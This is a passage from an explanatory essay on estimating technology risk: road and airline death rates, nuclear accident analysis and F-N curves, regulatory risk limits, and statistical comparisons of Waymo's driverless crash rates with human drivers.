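Other critics found the same pattern. According to *Letters/energy: calculating the risk*, a letter to *Science* in 1979, Inhaber's totals were about the same as those in the study he had mainly drawn on when it came to nuclear power, but 15 times as high for coal and 100 times as high for solar electricity. That alone would make solar look 100 times worse relative to nuclear. *Letters/energy: calculating the risks. 2* reports that he based his figure for sulphur dioxide deaths on emissions five times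 higher than those he said he was considering. This error made coal look worse, so his mistakes did not all favour conventional fuels.

A 1979 essay on the Cato Institute's website notes that Inhaber kept correcting his report, and asks why some critics wanted it withdrawn. At least one critique, *Risky business* in *Environment*, suggested other data sources and questioned whether future solar and wind plants would need the storage Inhaber assumed. *Energy Production Risks* (1981) traced the controversy partly to uncertainty about how to specify the energy systems. An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the plant's rate both with and without backup, so that readers can see how much assuming backup changes the result.

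### Roads and airliners

American roads have one of the longest series of risk rates. The early figures are approximate, because nobody measured mileage directly in 1921.

| United States | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,000 | about 24 | 12 |
| 1972 | about 55,000 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.1 | 11 |

Driving a mile in the United States is about 22 times safer than it was in 1921, but almost three times as many people die on the road each year because Americans drive about 60 times as many miles in total. The average resident's risk of dying on the road is nearly the same as it was a century ago.

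Suppose deaths per mile are proportional to mileage raised to the power −b. Total deaths are then proportional to mileage raised to the power 1 − b, so they rise with mileage if b is less than 1 and fall if it is more than 1. Between 1921 and 1972, b was about 0.55, and deaths quadrupled. Between 1972 and 2025, b was about 1.4, and deaths fell by a third. Because b changed between the two periods, this record doesn't provide a constant learning rate that an analyst could apply to another technology.

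Air safety improved faster. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death for airline passengers fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The later figure equals 73 deaths per billion boardings, in line with ICAO's recent rates. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold over that period, but the risk fell 39-fold, so total deaths also fell.

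Several things lowered the road death rate, and their effects are hard to separate. The rate had already fallen to about 5.5 by 1966, when Congress passed the law behind federal vehicle standards, so those standards can't explain the earlier decline. Better roads, traffic signals, licensing and drivers who had grown up with cars probably explain more of it. Seat belts, airbags, stricter drink-driving laws and faster treatment for the injured came later. NHTSA has estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, and that seat belts accounted for over half of them.

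Reliable jet engines, collision warnings and better crew training made flying safer. Airliner crashes are also easier to learn from than road accidents, because they are rare enough for investigators to spend a year or more on each. No country could do that for tens of thousands of road deaths a year. A finding about one aircraft can also lead to changes in every aircraft of that type.

### Do safer machines invite risk?

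Estimates of lives saved by seat belts rely mainly on how people fare in crashes, so they would miss any tendency of belted drivers to crash more often. Economists call this tendency risk compensation.

Suppose seat belts halve an occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by taking more risks and crashing 20 percent more often. Occupant deaths still fall by 40 percent (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6), but pedestrian deaths rise by 20 percent because belts don't protect pedestrians. Deaths outside the car are therefore a good test of whether belts lead drivers to take more risks.

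The economist Sam Peltzman applied this reasoning to American safety rules in 1975. He concluded that they had not reduced total road deaths, because extra deaths among pedestrians had offset the lives saved inside cars. A study of Munich taxis supported this reasoning. Drivers of taxis with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of taxis without them, and crashed about as often. By contrast, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths among other road users.

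These results are compatible if compensation depends on what the driver notices. A driver feels better brakes every day and can use them to go faster, whereas a belt makes no difference to an ordinary drive. Partial compensation is likely for some devices, but full compensation looks unlikely as a general rule. Some researchers argue that people adjust their behaviour to keep their overall risk constant. The similar figures per resident for 1921 and 2025 seem to support this, but the risk more than doubled in between, which a constant target doesn't easily explain.

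### Medicine

Doctors can count a drug's benefits and harms in the same unit, patients. The number needed to treat is how many patients must take a drug for one more to avoid a bad outcome. The number needed to harm is how many must take it for one more to suffer a side effect. Each is 1 divided by the difference in risk between treated and untreated patients.

The ASCEND trial (2018) compared aspirin with a dummy pill over an average of 7.4 years in 15,480 people with diabetes but no known cardiovascular disease. Serious vascular events, such as heart attacks or strokes, affected 8.5 percent of people on aspirin and 9.6 percent of those on the dummy pill. About 91 people would therefore need to take aspirin to prevent one person from having such an event (1 ÷ 0.011, the "number needed to treat"). Major bleeding affected 4.1 percent of people on aspirin and 3.2 percent of those on the dummy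 pill, or one extra case for about every 111 people treated (1 ÷ 0.009, the "number needed to harm").

Out of 1,000 people who take aspirin, about 11 avoid a vascular event and 9 have a major bleed they would not otherwise have had. If the two are equally bad, aspirin does slightly more good than harm, but the balance reverses if a bleed is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a vascular event. Counting both per 1,000 people makes the arithmetic simple, but someone still has to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a vascular event.

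The numbers also depend on the patient. Aspirin reduced vascular events by about 11 percent in relative terms. If that reduction is the same for everyone, the number needed to treat is about 44 for a patient with a 20 percent risk and 175 for one with a 5 percent risk. Patients at high risk of vascular events may also be more likely to bleed, so the harm may grow along with the benefit.

Aspirin trials assigned the drug at random, so the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. Accident records have no such group, so deaths per TWh measure the harm from coal power but not how many people would have died without electricity. *Public Health Impact of Coal and Electricity Consumption* (Tillett, 2011) describes an attempt to fill this gap by modelling infant mortality and life expectancy in 41 countries between 1965 and 2005. Electricity improves health by powering water supplies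 and replacing indoor fires, but coal smoke harms health, and the balance varied by country. Without random assignment, though, it is hard to separate the effect of electricity from other changes that happen as a country gets richer.

### What carries over to a new technology

Accident records that cover only part of a technology's history can understate or overstate its risk. A history of nuclear power that ended in 1985 would have missed both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a history of hydropower that began in 1990 would miss the Banqiao dam failure. But applying the 1921 road death rate to 2025 mileage would predict about 800,000 deaths a year, about 22 times the actual number.

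Reducing accident rates takes organised learning as well as time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims to work out better medical practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can wait for such records with advanced AI, because it changes so quickly that models based on past losses would always be out of date.

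Accident records also suffer from survivorship bias, because the technologies with long records are the ones people kept using. Passenger airships largely disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, so nobody knows how safe they would have become. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and a study of the drugs now on sale would leave it out. An average over the surviving technologies omits some that never had the chance to become safe and some that never would have, so it makes it look as though dangerous technologies usually become safe.

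Even the technologies that lasted may have done great harm at first. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an online essay, argues that farming and industrialisation hurt most of the people who lived through their early stages, although later generations gained enormously. It treats vaccines and sanitation as exceptions, and acknowledges that there are few examples and that the choice of comparison could determine the answer. Farming and industrialisation are also much broader than a car or a power station, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a particular machine's accident rate will fall. They are more relevant to who bears the harm, since a factory worker who died in 1840 gained nothing from later prosperity.

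## How do rare disasters change the comparison?

When one event causes most of the harm, as Banqiao did for hydropower and Fukushima for nuclear power, the average rate depends mainly on whether that event falls within the years an analyst studies.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 2,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. It kills two people a year on average. But it has a 97 percent chance of running for its first 30 years without an explosion, which would give it a recorded death rate of zero. If it explodes once in that time, the recorded rate will be about 67 deaths a year. No 30-year record can show the true average of two. A second plant, where falls and fires kill two workers every year, has the same average, but its risk is clear from its records within a few years.

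### The F-N curve

In an F-N curve, F(N) is the number of accidents per year that kill N or more people. Suppose an industry has 100 fatal accidents in 50 years, of which ten kill at least 10 people and one kills at least 100. Then F(1) is 2 a year, F(10) is 0.2 and F(100) is 0.02. On logarithmic scales these points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, because F(N) falls to a tenth each time N increases tenfold.

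Adding up the curve's values, F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on, gives the average number of deaths per year, because an accident that kills five people counts once in each of F(1) to F(5). If the curve is a line with a slope of −1, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people cause about as many deaths as those that kill 10 to 100. If the slope is −2, the larger accidents cause about a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones.

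Reactor designers had been expected to protect the public against a "maximum credible accident", so somebody had to decide which accidents were too unlikely to consider. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority instead plotted the amount of radioactive iodine an accident might release against how often it might happen, and drew a line to separate acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones. Later analysts replaced iodine with deaths on the horizontal axis.

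### Estimating accidents that have not happened

The US Reactor Safety Study (1975), also called WASH-1400, drew F-N curves for disasters that had never happened at an American reactor. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. American commercial reactors had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), so his team broke each possible accident into steps with better-known failure rates.

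An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The probabilities for the branches come from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting each year, and the core then melts only if both emergency pumps fail. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, both fail 1 time in 10,000, so the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year.

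This multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one in ten pump failures comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both pumps fail about 1 time in 900 and a meltdown becomes 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Most meltdowns would kill few people, so the study estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many. Air crashes killing 100 or more happened about every two years. These comparisons included only deaths soon after the accident. The study estimated later cancers separately, so a reader who saw only the meteorite comparison would have missed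 much of the harm.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that WASH-1400 had greatly understated its uncertainties. The study had said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. The reviewers pointed to thin data on component failures, questionable statistics, and the difficulty of modelling common causes and human behaviour. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They still thought fault trees and event trees were sound tools and wanted regulators to use them more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

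The later accident record is a rough check on the study's estimate. By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with three major meltdown accidents including Fukushima itself. That is about 1 in 4,800 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate and just inside its margin. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and counting each separately gives 1 in 2,900, which is outside the margin. Chernobyl's design was also very different from the two American reactors that Rasmussen's team had analysed, so the record is weak evidence for or against the estimate.

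### What a clean record can prove

An analyst can also get an upper limit on the probability of an accident from a record with no accidents. If each of n trials has the same probability p of an accident, independently of the others, the chance of no accidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Any higher value would have produced at least one accident more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

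After 200 reactor-years without a disaster, the upper limit on the rate is 3/200, or 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The American record in 1975 was therefore consistent with both Rasmussen's figure for meltdowns and a rate 300 times as high.

Even with a large fleet, it takes a long time to show that meltdowns are rare. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, assume that 388 reactors are operating worldwide. Ten years without a meltdown would give 3,880 reactor-years and an upper limit on the meltdown rate of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. At that rate, the fleet would still average one meltdown every 3.3 years. Lowering the limit to 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 155 years for this fleet.

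Some official limits are far too strict to verify with this kind of evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Showing this from experience alone would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, with an unchanged design. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis and component tests, which have the problems that the Lewis group found.

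### The tail of nuclear accidents

The bound limits how often accidents happen but not how bad they are. Wheatley and colleagues studied both, using 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. They counted any accident that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. For each accident, they added up the costs of clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million for each death. Because small accidents often go unreported, they fitted their curves only to accidents costing more than $20 million.

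The accident rate began falling in the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one accident a year worldwide. Median damage per accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest accidents made up a larger share of the total damage. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database.

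Wheatley and colleagues modeled the costs of accidents after 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an accident costs more than x is (u/x)^α. Here u is the $20 million cut-off and α is the tail exponent, which they estimated at 0.55. An accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold range of costs therefore adds nearly three times as much total damage as the range below it, and the average cost is infinite unless something limits the largest possible accident.

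They estimate the average yearly loss at about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much. The second figure looks a little high, since their formula gives about $4 billion with an exponent of 0.55. Either way, the average depends heavily on the assumed maximum cost of an accident, which nobody has observed.

The largest accidents may be worse than this distribution predicts. Under the Pareto model, the largest accident should account for about 45 percent of the total (roughly 1 − α). Its actual share is 60 percent, which would fit an exponent of 0.4. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", outliers produced by a different process, such as an unstoppable chain of failures. In the radiation data, Wheatley and colleagues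 found that Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym formed a separate cluster, with a p-value of 0.04. That result comes from only 15 accidents, and Kyshtym happened at a Soviet plutonium plant, not a power station. The evidence from costs was weaker, with p-values around 0.1.

Their most quoted result is a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, or one every 75 years on average. This estimate uses their highest accident rate and a heavier tail than the Pareto distribution for the largest accidents. With their lowest rate and the plain Pareto distribution, the estimate is one about every 190 years. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and the range from 75 to 190 years does not include uncertainty in the exponent.

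*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, a 2012 paper, reports that the probability of a loss in engineers' models falls quickly beyond $1 billion, while in the accident record it keeps declining slowly with no apparent cut-off. Safety analysts have replied that the models and the record measure different things. Many plant studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so they leave out floods and earthquakes. This is a fair defence of the method, but using such a study to estimate a plant's total risk would still give a number that is too low.

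Another objection is that old accidents are a poor guide to current reactors because the industry changes somewhat after each one. Operators introduced full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions after Three Mile Island, and Fukushima led to work on cooling reactors without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers successfully price the risks of firms that learn, and that the distribution of damage looked much the same in 1980–1989 as in 1990–2014. The second point is good evidence that the changes after Chernobyl did not reduce the proportion of accidents that cause extreme damage, although the largest accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed. They also say it is too early to judge the changes since Fukushima.

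The International Nuclear Event Scale, the usual public scale for nuclear accidents, makes it hard to see how severe the largest accidents are. It stops at 7, the score given to both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a score between 10 and 11 to match its cost. Averaging severity scores that have a fixed maximum would count the worst accident on record as only slightly worse than a much smaller one.

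### How regulators set limits

Regulators usually start with the risk to one person. Koessler and colleagues found that many use a limit of a one in a million chance of death a year, or one micromort. But regulators don't all use that number in the same way. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, compares the rules in several industries. For British industrial sites, one in a million is the level below which regulators don't normally ask for more safety. The maximum is 1 in 10,000 for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The Dutch rule for industrial sites uses one in a million as the maximum, and applies it to an imaginary person who stays in the same place all the time.

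Between the two British levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Supporters argue that this keeps companies looking for improvements even after they have brought the risk below the maximum. Critics find the rule vague and worry that it discourages innovation.

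A limit on each person's risk does not rule out catastrophes. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one in a million risk of death a year. The plant might kill one neighbour every 100 years on average, or have a one in a million chance each year of killing all 10,000 at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many regulators therefore add a "societal" limit, often drawn as a line on an F-N graph.

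These limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year. The first is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the second is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the gap may come from what each limit applies to, since a national trade in chemicals involves far more activity than one tunnel. Regulators can only check the Swiss limit with a model, because 100 billion years is several times the age of the universe.

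Under Dutch nuclear rules, the maximum allowed probability of an accident falls with the square of the death toll. An accident that kills at least 10 people must have a probability below 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 it is 1 in a billion. This is strict enough that deaths multiplied by probability must also fall, from 10 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0001 deaths a year, for 10 deaths to a hundredth of that for 1,000.

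Whether large accidents deserve this extra weight is partly a moral question. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town can destroy families and services that would survive 1,000 separate accidents across a country, and it may overwhelm hospitals. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. Spouge and Skjong note that measures against catastrophes can increase the risk of small accidents, in which case a squared rule could lead to more deaths overall. It seems reasonable to count a disaster's additional damage, but that would justify a squared rule only if total harm grows with the square of the death toll, so that an accident killing ten times as many people does about 100 times as much harm.

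### The maritime ratio

Shipping is one of the few industries where regulators derive risk limits from the benefits of an activity. In 2000, Norway proposed a method to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, and Spouge and Skjong later explained and updated it. The method uses airline data to set an acceptable number of deaths per dollar of revenue, then applies that ratio to passenger ships. It uses airlines because they have good accident statistics and a strong safety record, whereas occasional huge accidents make the average for passenger ships unreliable.

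The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide airline deaths by airline passenger revenue to get a target ratio, q.
2. Multiply q by the ship's yearly revenue, R, to get its acceptable average number of deaths per year, qR.
3. Spread those deaths along an F-N line with a slope of −1. If M people can be on board, the line is F(N) = qR ÷ (N × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.
4. Draw an upper limit ten times as high as this line and a lower limit a tenth as high. Risks above the upper limit are intolerable, and those below the lower one are negligible.

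Adding up F(N) for every N gives the average number of deaths, which is where the sum H comes from. The method sets that total to qR, so F(1) must be qR divided by H.

In 2012, airline accidents killed 414 people worldwide and airlines earned $638 billion, about 12 percent of it from freight. Excluding freight revenue, the target ratio is about 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. At that ratio, a ferry carrying 1,000 passengers and earning $50 million a year from tickets would have an acceptable average of 0.0365 deaths a year. H is about 7.5 for 1,000 people, so F(1) is about 0.005 a year. For accidents killing 100 or more people, the upper limit is once in 2,000 years for each ship and the lower limit is once in 200,000 years.

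The limits for 1,000 deaths can be set beside those of the other industries:

| Activity | Unacceptable above, per year | Acceptable or negligible below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Ferry with 1,000 passengers | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Nuclear installations, Netherlands | 1 in 1 billion | – |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

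The ferry's limit depends heavily on choices other than the airline ratio. The factor of ten in step 4 lets a ship at the upper limit cause ten times as many deaths per dollar as airlines do. The slope matters even more for disasters. With the same average of 0.0365 deaths a year, a slope of −2 would make the line about 220 times stricter for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

An F-N line can also reject the safer of two ships. Suppose one ferry's only fatal risk is an accident killing 100 people, with a frequency of 0.0006 a year. That exceeds the upper limit of 0.0005 for that death toll, so the ferry fails, although it kills an average of 0.06 people a year. Another ferry that stays just below the upper limit at every death toll would pass, even though it kills an average of about 0.37 people a year. Spouge and Skjong recommend using the lines as guidelines and also checking whether further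 safety measures are worth their cost.

The method also assumes that a ratio people have tolerated in aviation is acceptable at sea, the same inference Starr's critics disputed. The ratio is not very stable either. Norway's original figure, from 1990–1994, was 5.1 deaths per billion dollars, seven times the updated one. Airline deaths were much lower in 2013 than in 2012 and much higher in 2014, so the ratio depends a good deal on the year chosen.

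Revenue is a questionable measure of benefit. Although the airline ratio became seven times stricter, the limit for a typical ferry only halved, mostly because the estimate of yearly ticket revenue per passenger place rose from about $8,200 to $50,000. (Spouge and Skjong attribute the small change to lower revenue per passenger, but their figures show a rise.) A ferry company that raised its fares without losing customers would be allowed more deaths, although its passengers would be no better off. Revenue also excludes benefits that nobody pays the company for. Koessler and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem for AI, and give scientific advances as an example of such a benefit.

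A limit for each ship also doesn't cap deaths across the industry, because each new ship raises the total allowed. In 2003 EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, adopted a stricter objective, under which the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not increase however much traffic grows. Spouge and Skjong call this very demanding for a growing industry. Collisions tend to rise with the square of traffic, so if the number of flights doubled, controllers would have to prevent three quarters of the collisions that would otherwise occur to keep the total the same.

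## How safe per mile are self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars run on learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They also have better data on exposure, measured here in miles driven, than any other kind of AI. Waymo, the main American operator of driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The law requires companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, so analysts can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for people driving in the same cities.

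### Reporting crashes and miles

Since 2014, California has required companies that test driverless cars to report every collision that causes death, injury or any property damage. They must file each report within ten days, and must also report their total autonomous miles once a year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

The federal regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a driverless car's crash on a public road if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or if the driverless car hit something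 or was the only vehicle involved. The rules apply if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control at the last moment. A company that fails to report properly can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps these rules and mentions a plan to turn them into a regulation. The agency declined to require companies to report near misses because that would mean more work for them.

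Federal rules do not require companies to report mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. They also had to remove duplicates from the federal crash file, which reduced it from 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The $1,000 threshold probably reduced the number of reports after June 2025, even if the cars drove as before.

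### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (by the 3/n rule, 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

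The 275 million miles is a minimum because it allows no deaths. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving its first 275 million miles without a death. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND, where Kalra and Paddock worked, put the distance needed to show a 20 percent improvement at 5 billion miles.

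Waymo almost certainly passed 275 million miles in July 2026. It was 3.7 million short at the end of June and had been driving about 4 million miles a week. But the calculation also requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo reports deaths only as part of a category called "serious injury or worse". Its published figures imply three crashes in that category, not counting any for which it has yet to obtain a police report.

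The figure of 1.09 is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo because it is a national rate of deaths, whereas Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in. Counted that way, a fatal collision between two cars would count once for each car. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. The probability of one or none would be below 2 percent, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if Waymo's cars had been in that few. The probability would be 6 percent for two or fewer and 15 percent for three or fewer. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

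### Waymo's comparison

There are now enough injury crashes to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues have published peer-reviewed comparisons covering 7.1 million miles (2024) and 56.7 million miles (2025). The first found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The second divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo now updates the results on its website using the same methods, but no journal has reviewed the newest numbers.

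The researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count the vehicles in each crash. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look much safer, at 1.9 per million miles nationally instead of 3.3.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
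4. They raise the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The fourth step divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which increases it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The 0.68 comes from a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

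### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. The preprint, which has not yet passed peer review, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They left the human police reports unchanged and removed Waymo's trivial crashes. To identify these, they read Waymo's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors.

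The answer matters a great deal, because driverless cars report scratches that most drivers would ignore:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.5 | 1.8 times as many |
| Reportable to police, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68 percent fewer |
| Clearly reportable to police | 25 | 0.50 | 88 percent fewer |

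Comparing the first row with the human rate of 4.06 per million miles is unfair, because the human rate includes only crashes that police recorded. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, which is cautious because it counts every "maybe" against Waymo. Their ratings also seem consistent with police involvement. Across driverless and supervised crashes together, police were involved in 68 percent of those the researchers rated as reportable, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the rest.

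Their results for injuries are close to Waymo's:

| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85) |
| Injury, reportable to police | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89) |
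| Any crash reportable to police | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from the crash counts as if the human benchmark were exact, so they leave out any error in the matching. That error could be large in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted the benchmark towards the busy streets it serves. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the benchmark under both methods, by 90 percent under Waymo's and 76 percent under Teoh and colleagues'.

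Teoh and colleagues still depended on Waymo for the mileage and for the descriptions of its crashes. Overstated mileage is unlikely to explain their result, because Waymo would have to have driven only about 16 million of the 50 million miles it claimed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided using mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between a fifth and just over half of their share of human ones. This doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often, but it fits Waymo's finding that they rarely hit things on their own.

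Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims per mile than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Claims data don't depend on police reports, but the study was not fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

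Several types of crash are still too rare to compare. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo collisions with cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with an expected 65, which is much stronger evidence that its cars are safer around cyclists.

### Which roads and which drivers?

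Waymo's cities get little snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with people driving in the same areas. This is a good answer for those areas, but it gives no reason to expect an 82 percent reduction on a snowy highway.

Even within a city, Waymo's driving differs from human driving in some ways. Waymo can't adjust its comparison for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. If that is because Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, its true advantage may be larger. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared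 with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. More driving on slow roads would make injuries less likely.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but careful, sober drivers would be a tougher comparison. Nobody knows how many miles they drive, so there is no reliable crash rate for them.

### Software updates and remote staff

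Waymo keeps changing its software, so its crash rate is an average over many versions. The company replies that much of its mileage is recent, and more than a third of its miles do come from the first half of 2026. Splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but 2023 had only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance.

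A long average can also hide a bad software update. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for a week before engineers fixed it, it would cause about three extra crashes over the 4 million miles driven that week, barely changing a total of 183. So although the average is good evidence about the service as a whole, it is weak evidence about the software version on the road today.

Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in confusing situations. The company says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with industry practice. The crash rate for the cars and staff together is the right measure of risk to passengers and pedestrians. It is less useful for studying the learned system, because the published data do not show how many crashes the staff helped to prevent. The rate could also change if Waymo had fewer remote staff per car as it grew.

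### Fault and empty seats

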